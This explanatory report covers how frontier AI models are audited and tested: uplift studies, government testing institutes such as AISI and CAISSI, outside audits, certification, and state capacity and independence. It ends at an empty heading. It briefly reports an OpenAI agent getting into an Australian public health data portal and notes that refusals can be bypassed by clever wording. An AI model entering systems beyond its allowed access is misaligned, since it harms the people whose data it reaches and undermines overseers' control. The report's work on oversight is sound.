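# Auditing AI models: what governments must be able to do themselves, and how outside audits can be made credible

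## What it means to audit an AI model, and who does it

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Governments, business customers and insurers have begun to ask for audits because they increasingly act on claims about AI that they cannot confirm themselves. People often use "audit" loosely, for anything from a test of a model to a certificate on a company's website. These rest on different evidence and leave different things unchecked.

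Before releasing a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability then available), a developer might claim, "this model cannot give a novice real help with a cyberattack." The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, uses a nearly identical sentence about biological weapons as its sample safety claim in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

The claim is ambiguous in three ways. A novice might be a teenager who has never programmed or a computer science student who has never broken into a computer system. "Real help" needs a comparison, presumably with what the same person could do using a search engine. "Cannot" could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but refuses to use it for this purpose. Developers usually assess the model's capabilities first and, if it crosses a danger threshold, then assess whether the safeguards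 hold. The claim is fairly secure if the model lacks the skill, at least until someone trains it further or gives it better tools. It is less secure if the model only refuses, because a cleverly worded request may get past the refusal.

### Four ways to support the claim

The developer will normally start with its own evaluation, a test of what an AI model or system does or can do. A common test of hacking ability is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are easy to repeat and score, but a reviewer should ask, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, whether they test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Because the model works alone, they also don't measure how much it would help a novice.

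A human uplift study measures how much a model helps novices complete a task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describe these studies as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people without the relevant skills, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and compare how many in each group finish the task. If a small study finds no uplift, the model may still help. Suppose each group has 50 people and five in each succeed. The measured uplift is zero, but the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the trial could not rule out that the model doubles a novice's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

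Nor have researchers settled how to run these trials. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of a study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published draft guidance only in November 2026. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

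A government test is also an evaluation, run by the state instead of the developer. A state team gets the model, often before release, chooses its own tasks and has its own specialists try to get dangerous help from it. A team using a different method has some chance of finding what the developer's test missed. A government may also know things about real attackers that no company knows, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment is particularly useful in classified or highly specialised areas. There is some evidence that government testing works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Still, a test covers only the model the team received, during the days it had access. Finding out whether the company later shipped the same version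 requires examining the company itself.

An outside audit covers that sort of question. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. For the claim about the novice, an auditor might rerun a few of the developer's tests, starting with any result that fell just short of the danger threshold. The auditor would then check the records to see whether the developer ran other tests and left out the bad results, whether the tested version and its safeguards match the released one, who signed off, and how close the launch date was. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, partly because a model can do harm without being released, for instance when staff use it internally. The confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves depends heavily on what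 the company let the auditor see, and the same paper proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for stating that confidence.

Certification is a written statement by a certifier that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. The claim that a model gives "no real help to a novice" cannot be certified, because there is no agreed technical standard for it. A company can get a certificate for something related. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the routines an organisation uses to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and correct mistakes. The certificate tells a customer that these routines exist, and they may well include testing for misuse, but it provides no direct evidence about the model. A company could hold the certificate honestly and still sell a model that gives a beginner step-by-step help with a ransomware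 attack.

Certifiers can themselves be accredited. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent to do its work. The *Glossary* of StandardsPortal.org, a US reference site, limits the term to specific tasks, so accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a body can test a model for hacking skill. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that UKAS, the national accreditation service, was still piloting accreditation for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

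Readers of this evidence want assurance, a term from older fields that means justified confidence in the claim. An earlier UK government report on AI assurance pointed out that financial reporting, product safety and cyber security all have independent assurance providers, backed by standards and accreditation. Most of that support is still missing for assessing a frontier model's hacking ability, so confidence has to rest mainly on the evaluations.

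### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify those who check a product by their relation to it. The developer is the first party, its customer is the second, and anyone who is neither is a third party. A government can be a second or a third party. A state team that tests a model on the public's behalf acts as a third party, but when a government buys AI, its testers work for the customer. The US testing centre does both kinds of work, since NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports evaluations for federal procurement.

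That centre is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of NIST and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. AISI tests models and researches the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. Neither body is a regulator. The EU AI Office is closer to one, because it is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, under a law that lets the Commission demand documents and fine companies.

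Outside government, non-profit evaluators such as METR test frontier models and publish much of what they find. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Commercial firms sell audits, tests and certificates. One of them, BSI, which is also Britain's national standards body, offers a service that checks whether an AI system's algorithms and data perform as intended. Standards bodies, chiefly ISO and IEC at the international level, write the criteria that certifiers apply. Insurers are involved less directly. They must price the harm an AI system might cause, and Brundage and colleagues note that some have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. An insurer that covers only audited companies could create a lot of demand for audits.

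The usual arrangements look like this, though individual contracts vary.

| Check | Who checks whom | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The developer checks its own model | The developer | The developer; the public sees what the developer publishes |
| Customer's check | A buyer checks a supplier's product | The buyer | The buyer, and sometimes the supplier |
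| Government test | A state team checks a developer's model | Taxpayers | The government and usually the developer; the public may get a summary |
| Outside audit | A firm or non-profit checks a company | Usually the audited company; sometimes donors | The company; outsiders may get a shortened version |
| Certification | A certifier checks a company against a standard | The company | Anyone can see the certificate; the detailed findings stay private |
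| Accreditation | An accreditation body checks a certifier or auditor | The certifier or auditor | Anyone can look up the accreditation |

When an outside firm does the audit, the company being audited tends to pay for it and receive the fullest account of the result. Financial auditors have long worked on the same terms, with well-known failures.

### From the first promises to the auditor deadline

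Outside checking of frontier models began with voluntary commitments. The Biden administration announced commitments from leading AI companies on 21 July 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

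The first state institutes came that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The British and American bodies were both first called the "AI Safety Institute". According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. Britain replaced it with "security", and in June the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American institute as CAISI.

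Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For much of this, providers check themselves and show a regulator what they did.

The United States continued to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, all six companies that had signed (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. This is more definite than anything in the 2023 commitments because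 it specifies an external auditor and a date for hiring one. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The information problem

Auditing AI models is hard because outsiders have limited information. To judge the claim about the novice, for example, they have only the model's public behaviour and whatever the developer chose to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Those conditions can completely change what a score means. If a model fails a hacking exercise after one attempt with no tools, the result is very weak evidence that it can't hack. The evidence is much stronger if specialists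 spent a week trying to help it succeed and gave it every tool they had. Outsiders never see some systems at all, because the company uses them only internally or offers a version with fewer guardrails to selected customers.

Publishing everything would be a poor remedy. A full account of the prompts that got attack advice out of a model would show others how to get it too. If test questions leak, later models may learn the answers in training, which makes the test useless. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are valuable to competitors and thieves. Much of the secrecy is therefore legitimate, but not all of it. According to the UK government's roadmap, firms withhold information from the people assuring their systems partly to protect commercial confidentiality, but also because they put delivering their product first, do not know what risks their systems pose, or fear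 handing over too much when nobody has said what an assurer needs. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons is behind a refusal.

The people who could best settle the matter work for the developer, which gains from a favourable answer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that would undergo the audits, gives a milder account. It treats outside assessments as a complement to internal work, suited to "appropriate contexts", and says that internal teams know their systems deeply while few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Both accounts are plausible, but both come from interested parties. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of the testing organisation Apollo Research, METR,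 the AI Underwriting Company and the certification firm UL Solutions, all of which stand to gain work or influence if auditing spreads.

A government is better placed than most outsiders to audit AI models, because it has long experience handling secrets and its testers' pay does not depend on whether a model is released. But it may also want AI investment, and may already be a large customer, so it has its own interests in the outcome. Access to a developer's secrets will also be of little use to it unless it employs people who can tell a strong test from a weak one.

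## What a government needs to be able to do itself

A government can have others check some of the claims it relies on about AI models. It can hire testers, use another country's results or make companies pay for audits. But some checks are hard to hand over, because they involve secrets or legal powers, or because a government that stops doing them can no longer judge the work it buys.

### Seven functions

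| Function | Skills and facilities | Can a government buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting risk thresholds | Risk analysts, subject specialists, officials who answer for the choice | Advice, but not the decision |
| Running tests | Machine-learning engineers, specialists in fields such as hacking or biology, computing power | Mostly |
| Reading other people's tests critically | A few people who have run such tests, and a statistician | Only in part, since someone must also judge the second opinion |
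| Handling classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattack | Security-cleared staff, secure rooms, isolated computers | Only from cleared bodies under close state control |
| Negotiating with suppliers | Commercial lawyers, engineers, knowledge of prices and rival products | Advice, but officials must commit the state |
| Investigating incidents | Forensic engineers, power to demand records and question staff | The forensic work, but not the powers |
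| Supervising auditors | Experienced auditors, capacity to repeat some of their tests, power to bar bad ones | Some inspection work, but not the sanctions |

A government needs to be able to set the thresholds for acceptable risk itself. To assess the claim that a model cannot give a novice real help with a cyberattack, specialists can estimate how much the model raises a novice's chance of success and what the extra attacks might cost. But whether a rise from 10% to 12% is acceptable is a political choice, and the public should be able to hold someone responsible for it.

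Governments can buy testing more easily than any other function, and they can buy the equipment too. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that US defence and intelligence bodies have invited companies to supply an evaluation harness, the software that runs a model through tasks and measures its performance.

Governments need to be able to investigate incidents themselves, because investigators need the developer's logs and a contractor has no right to demand them. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Governments also need to be able to respond to concerns from outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators to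 work inside AI companies, recommends that they take serious concerns to a government body if the company's board fails to deal with them. For this to achieve much, the body needs people who understand the concerns and have the power to act on them.

### Doing the work or hiring it out

The need for secrecy is a strong reason for governments to do some testing themselves. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers must know which steps most amateurs fail at, and a list of those steps is itself dangerous. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that use a model's internals. Its reasons are that the risks are large, the information is sensitive, and AI companies' claims are costly to verify. It would have private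 firms do most other work under public oversight, including tests of outputs alone and audits of a company's governance and security.

State testers also don't lose business by reporting a problem. A private evaluator that hopes for another contract from the same developer might soften its conclusions without quite meaning to.

The first argument for outside work is that governments adapt slowly and pay less than industry. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and to adapt when developers change how their models work. Low pay doesn't always prevent governments from hiring experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with recruiting top technical people for less than they could earn in industry. But AISI is a prominent institute with unusually interesting work, and an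 ordinary department may not be able to recruit the same way.

Outside bodies can also cover more subjects, since no government team will have specialists in every field where a model might do harm. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can require evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. The paper promotes its own method for filling that gap, but the point seems right for fields such as medicine or child protection.

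Political pressure is another reason to involve outsiders. A minister seeking an AI company's investment can pressure a state team more easily than a university or a charity can be pressured. Pressure can also come from abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI went 17 days without its usual access. Outside evaluators are vulnerable too, because a developer can stop working with them.

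Governments can split the work of a single test with outsiders. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues treat developing an evaluation and conducting it as separate jobs, though they note that the boundary sometimes blurs. A state team might write and run the secret tasks, while a contractor runs several hundred ordinary ones. Brundage and colleagues similarly favor private auditors working under public rules because this spreads the work across institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. This seems a better reason for using outsiders than any general claim that companies are more competent than governments.

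### The informed buyer

A government that does none of this work will struggle to judge the people it hires to do it. Officials need some knowledge of the work to write down what the government needs, choose between bidders and decide whether the finished work is any good. British public auditors call a buyer with enough of this knowledge an "intelligent client".

Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed all 40 of its hacking tasks. Someone who has run such tests will know to ask how many attempts the model had at each task, what tools it could use, and whether it refused any of the tasks. A reader without that experience may accept the report because its length and charts make it look thorough.

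*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, contains evidence of this problem in ordinary technology purchasing. Officials working on an automated decision system at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that, with little technical expertise, they had struggled to set useful criteria for choosing a supplier.

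*Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, was harsher about technology contracts in general. It found that government "struggles to act as an intelligent client", based on a review of the office's past reports and interviews with senior officials and suppliers. A central team of 15 people dealt with the government's 19 strategic digital suppliers, while the public sector spent at least £14 billion a year on technology. Commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that technical specialists considered essential and counted the cuts as "savings". In five large programmes, the government's approach to suppliers contributed to a combined delay of at least 29 years and more than £3 billion in extra costs.

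The National Audit Office's figures show that a government can employ thousands of procurement staff and still lack the knowledge it needs when it buys. They can't show how much a better-informed buyer would have saved, because they cover IT projects rather than AI audits and the office picked out programmes that had run into trouble.

The informed-buyer argument is strong today but may weaken as the auditing profession matures. People often buy services they cannot judge. Patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, for example, so they rely on medical licensing, the hospital's reputation and the threat of a lawsuit. AI auditing has few such safeguards so far, since accreditation is still at an early stage and auditors have had little time to build a record.

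A small government team that runs a few tests of its own each year and repeats a sample of each contractor's tests probably knows enough to spot a bad report, so the government need not do most of the testing itself. The team does have to keep testing, because former testers who only manage contracts would soon be out of date.

### A research centre between developer and agency

Mingyan Liu proposes a middle route in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), in which federally funded research centres would test frontier models for the US government. Universities or non-profits usually run these centres. MIT, for example, runs Lincoln Laboratory. Several centres already do classified work on cyber security and AI.

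Liu criticizes Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to write the classified benchmarks that define such a model, and the NSA's director decides which models meet them. Liu objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and standing to catch a mistake. The NSA might flag a harmless model and needlessly delay its release, or miss a dangerous one. Developers would also have no way to tell whether the agency treated them all alike, and since the scheme is voluntary, they might decline to take part.

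Her alternative has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns a research centre to it, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsoring agency a classified report, which gives the methods and limitations and states for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
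5. The NSA's director makes the final decision with that report in hand.

Liu compares this to the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time but doesn't estimate how much. She considers the delay manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, but her staffing estimates suggest there could be little spare capacity. She allows 20 to 30 staff-years annually to run 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly one staff-year each. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, so each evaluation would need about a dozen people working full-time. Two models arriving together would occupy nearly the whole team, and any other developer would have to wait.

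Secure equipment and report-writing bring the total to 38–58 staff-years. Liu suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, subject to a formal estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger in-house centre, an expanded CAISI (as CAISSI was then called), would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. But that centre would also do research and advise the president in emergencies. Liu doubts that CAISI as it stands could test enough models within 30 days, and thinks the security agencies are unlikely to give classified work to a public-facing body.

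The proposal only partly answers her own objection, because the NSA would still help write the standard and would still make the decision. But a director who disagreed with the test would face a written record that someone else had produced. The centres would be independent of AI developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* also lists long-standing concerns about weak agency oversight, "mission creep" and contracts awarded without competition. Liu replies that such problems do little to reduce the quality of the centres' technical work. That may be true, but weak oversight matters more when a centre's main advantage is that others can trust it. Her plan would still improve on the current arrangement, and the one-year pilot she offers as a fallback would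 show whether 30 days is enough.

### Skills in ordinary departments and regulators

Most officials who rely on claims about AI work outside specialist testing institutes. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 70% of the British government bodies that responded said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, cites this figure and also reports that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

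The government has since set a target of raising digital, data and cyber staff from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030, according to a July letter to the committee from Mian (2026), the senior official at the UK's science and technology department. Mian admitted in the letter that the government has no clear forecast of how many people with AI skills it will need. Departments may also be unable to recruit permanent digital staff even when they have the funds, and so continue to rely on temporary workers, according to an earlier letter from Mian quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). When those workers leave, they take with them knowledge that the government needs to be an informed buyer.

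GAO found similar problems in the United States. It examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. Officials at all five said they had too little access to technical experts and found it hard to determine how to test AI before and after buying it. GAO did not choose the acquisitions at random, so the results don't show how common these problems are across the government. But the sample included agencies with relatively mature AI purchasing, so other agencies are unlikely to be doing much better.

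A government agency can also lose AI expertise while its use of AI grows. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the US tax agency, counted 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. One research group there lost 63 people who had worked on AI full- or part-time, and the agency had no plan for replacing their skills. Its list of AI uses also left out several tools meant to help build criminal cases, and an agency can hardly commission an audit of a system missing from its own records.

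Financial regulators, who are used to supervising complicated firms, report gaps too. S&P Global cites a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors around the world in which 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools. In a separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 24% of authorities collected data on how the industry uses AI and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and some regulators may have been too modest or too generous. The data-collection figures are harder to dismiss, because a regulator that doesn't know which firms use AI can't decide where to send an auditor.

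### A minimum for a large state, a small state and a city

A large state with frontier developers or serious enemies needs all seven functions. It should run its own tests where it holds secret knowledge, mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and do enough other testing to stay an informed buyer. It can hire outsiders for most routine testing and most audits of companies. Its central teams can also help weaker departments. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, told GAO that it tests the performance of leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

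A small state can't do this and probably shouldn't try. It still needs a few people who can read a foreign institute's report and tell whether the findings apply at home, where the language, the hospitals or the power grid may differ. It also needs someone with legal power to investigate an incident, a few staff with security clearances who can receive allies' warnings, and officials who decide what risk the country will accept. It can negotiate jointly with its neighbours and recognise auditors that a larger state supervises, provided it can withdraw that recognition.

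Sharing staff would also help. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* recommends a shared pool of experts for regulators, partly to avoid duplicated work. Four British regulators already do something more modest through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its audit group meets to compare methods and legal powers, and plans sessions on running tests in different sectors (DRCF, 2026). A small country's regulators could copy this at little cost, but they would still need someone who can run the tests.

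A city buys AI products, such as a system that sorts housing applications, and needs to know whether they work on its own cases. It has no reason to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. At a minimum it needs a complete list of the AI it uses, a named official who can switch a system off and report an incident, and at least one person who can question a supplier's test results. That person should keep a set of past cases that the supplier has never seen, and test the product on them before the city signs a contract and again after major updates. Cities can share the rest, including lawyers and negotiators. In Britain they mostly don't. More than 320 local councils negotiate their own technology deals, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers* (2025).

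## Staffing, funding and protecting a government testing team

A large state that wants to test frontier models itself has to hire people whom AI companies also want, pay for a lot of computing power, and protect the team when its results are unwelcome. Some of the British, American and European institutes are much better equipped for this than others.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
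|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $89 million), before the extra money announced in October 2026 | $10 million | Comes out of the European Commission's general budget |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | A few dozen at most, judging by the budget | Over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Pay against industry | Lower; up to about £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | Lower; the ordinary federal scale stops just under $200,000 | Lower; follows the EU's staff pay scales |
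| Computing power | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | Must come from its own budget or from partners | May appoint outside experts to run tests for it |
| Legal position | Directorate of the science department, with no regulatory powers | Part of NIST; a bill to put it into law is before Congress | Part of the Commission, with powers to demand documents, test models and fine companies |
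| What it publishes | Test results, research papers, a trends report, software | Reports on models until 2026, when they stopped | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |

The £66 million is the AI Security Institute's own figure for each financial year. The government's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million of a £2 billion allocation for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) says the £2 billion runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, AISI's share is £60 million a year, close to its own figure.

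On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period for this money. Spread over the same four years, it would raise AISI's budget to about £90 million a year. Spread over two years, it would raise the budget to £120 million a year before it fell back to £60 million, so AISI would be unwise to use the new money to hire permanent staff.

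The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, but its headcount can't be compared directly with AISI's, because much of the Office's work is legal and administrative.

### How AISI recruited

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and borrowed academics from Oxford and Cambridge while it built its own team. It had just over 30 technical staff, according to an early version of its website, and now has more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute describes itself as "a startup in the government", which has meant getting around several of the civil service's usual rules.

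The most important exception is pay. AISI's 2025 advertisements for technical staff offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000. This combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which made up more than half of the package at the top of the range. That is high pay for a British civil servant, but leading American developers have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for comparable work, plus shares.

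Hiring was also faster than usual. Civil service rules normally require an open competition for each post, but departments can make temporary appointments and take people on secondment for up to two years without one. (Someone on secondment works for the government temporarily while still employed by a university or company.) AISI has advertised many technical jobs as fixed-term posts, loans or secondments. A researcher who doesn't want a civil service career may well agree to two years, particularly if the job offers early access to new models and a chance to influence policy.

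These arrangements can create conflicts of interest. People on two-year terms start looking for their next job after about 18 months, and their most likely employers include the companies whose models they test. Secondments from developers would be worse, since a tester might have to judge a model made by the company that still employs them. Recruiting from universities is safer, though many academics have grants from AI companies or former students who work at them.

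Salaries probably aren't AISI's main expense. Paying 100 technical staff the top advertised rate would take £14.5 million, or 22% of its £66 million budget. The rest has to cover pensions and taxes, policy and operations staff, contractors, and research grants, for which AISI is raising more than £15 million. The public supercomputers it uses appear to be funded separately, so the British state probably spends more than £66 million on this work.

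AISI has produced a good deal with this money. DSIT, the science department, says in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI has also published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. In another study, it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

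It is harder to say what AISI has prevented. The count of models comes from DSIT, which runs AISI, and the number of tests is weak evidence of their quality. We also don't know whether an institute with half the money would have found most of the same problems or none of them.

### Inspect

AISI's most widely useful product may be Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations. To use it, a tester supplies three things:

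1. a set of tasks, such as 40 computers to break into, each with the correct answer or another way to recognise success;
2. a method for attempting them, including the instructions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts;
3. a scoring rule, which may be an exact match, a program that checks the result, or another model acting as a judge.

Inspect then runs the chosen model through the tasks, on a sealed-off computer if the tasks are risky, and logs each step. The tester can swap in a different model without changing anything else, which makes the results easier to compare.

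An official who has the log of a contractor's test can check how it was run and repeat a few of the tasks, which helps the government to be an informed buyer. DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point". The department is praising its own work, but the software is public and anyone can check it.

Giving the software away also saves money for testers in other countries. A small country's team can start with Inspect and spend its budget on tasks in its own language. But sharing software doesn't improve the tasks, and an error in a popular test can spread to everyone who copies it. AISI also has to keep its most dangerous tasks private, so outsiders can check its tools more easily than its conclusions about weapons.

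### CAISSI in 2026

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If AISI's extra £120 million covers four years, the fraction falls to about one-twelfth.

In April the centre got a new director, whom the administration fired within days. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, head of the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported it, citing the news site The Information.

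On 25 June the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, but withdrew that too.

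The second director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In October, The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. People with different loyalties therefore agree that the centre is moving closer to the president, but they disagree about why.

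NIST did publish its draft guidance on uplift studies in November, but guidance on how to test is much less sensitive than a finding that a named company's model is dangerous.

### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics of the move think the White House could tone down or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. This is plausible, because Trump's administration wants American companies to lead in AI, and a finding that delays a release would hinder that. Testers who know their last two directors left within months may also soften a report before anyone asks them to.

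The other reading is that a $10 million unit deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that moving it nearer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Even excellent tests can't inform a release decision if the people making it never see the results.

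The order of events doesn't settle the dispute. The reports had stopped by August, before the planned move became public, so the move itself can't have caused them to stop. But the two White House officials were invited in about April to help manage the centre, and their involvement could have. Outsiders don't have enough information to tell, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

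A testing team close to a head of government can still give blunt warnings in public. AISI advertises its backing from the Prime Minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Yet in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), publicly warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they held this belief with great uncertainty. They also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the day after it arrived and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript posted by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with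 Andy Burnham*.

This is only mild evidence of independence, because the warning suited the Prime Minister, who had already said he would put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. A harder test would be an AISI report that embarrassed a company about to build a data centre in Britain. The department that contains AISI also designates zones for AI development and has a fund of up to £500 million for British AI firms. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (June 2025) described AISI as separating from government to become an arm's-length body, which would have put some distance between testing AI and supporting the industry, but AISI still describes itself as part of the department.

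Publishing results seems to protect a testing team more than its place in government does. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. That agency also answers to a politically appointed cabinet secretary, but if it stopped publishing crash results, carmakers, journalists and buyers would notice at once. Publishing regularly would protect AI testers in the same way.

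Congress could build some of this protection into its bill. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to close. The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. To prevent a repeat of 2026, the law should also give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for stated reasons, and set a deadline for publishing at least a summary of each test. The publication deadline may be more dependable than the director's protections, because American courts have become less willing to limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

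### What $10 million buys

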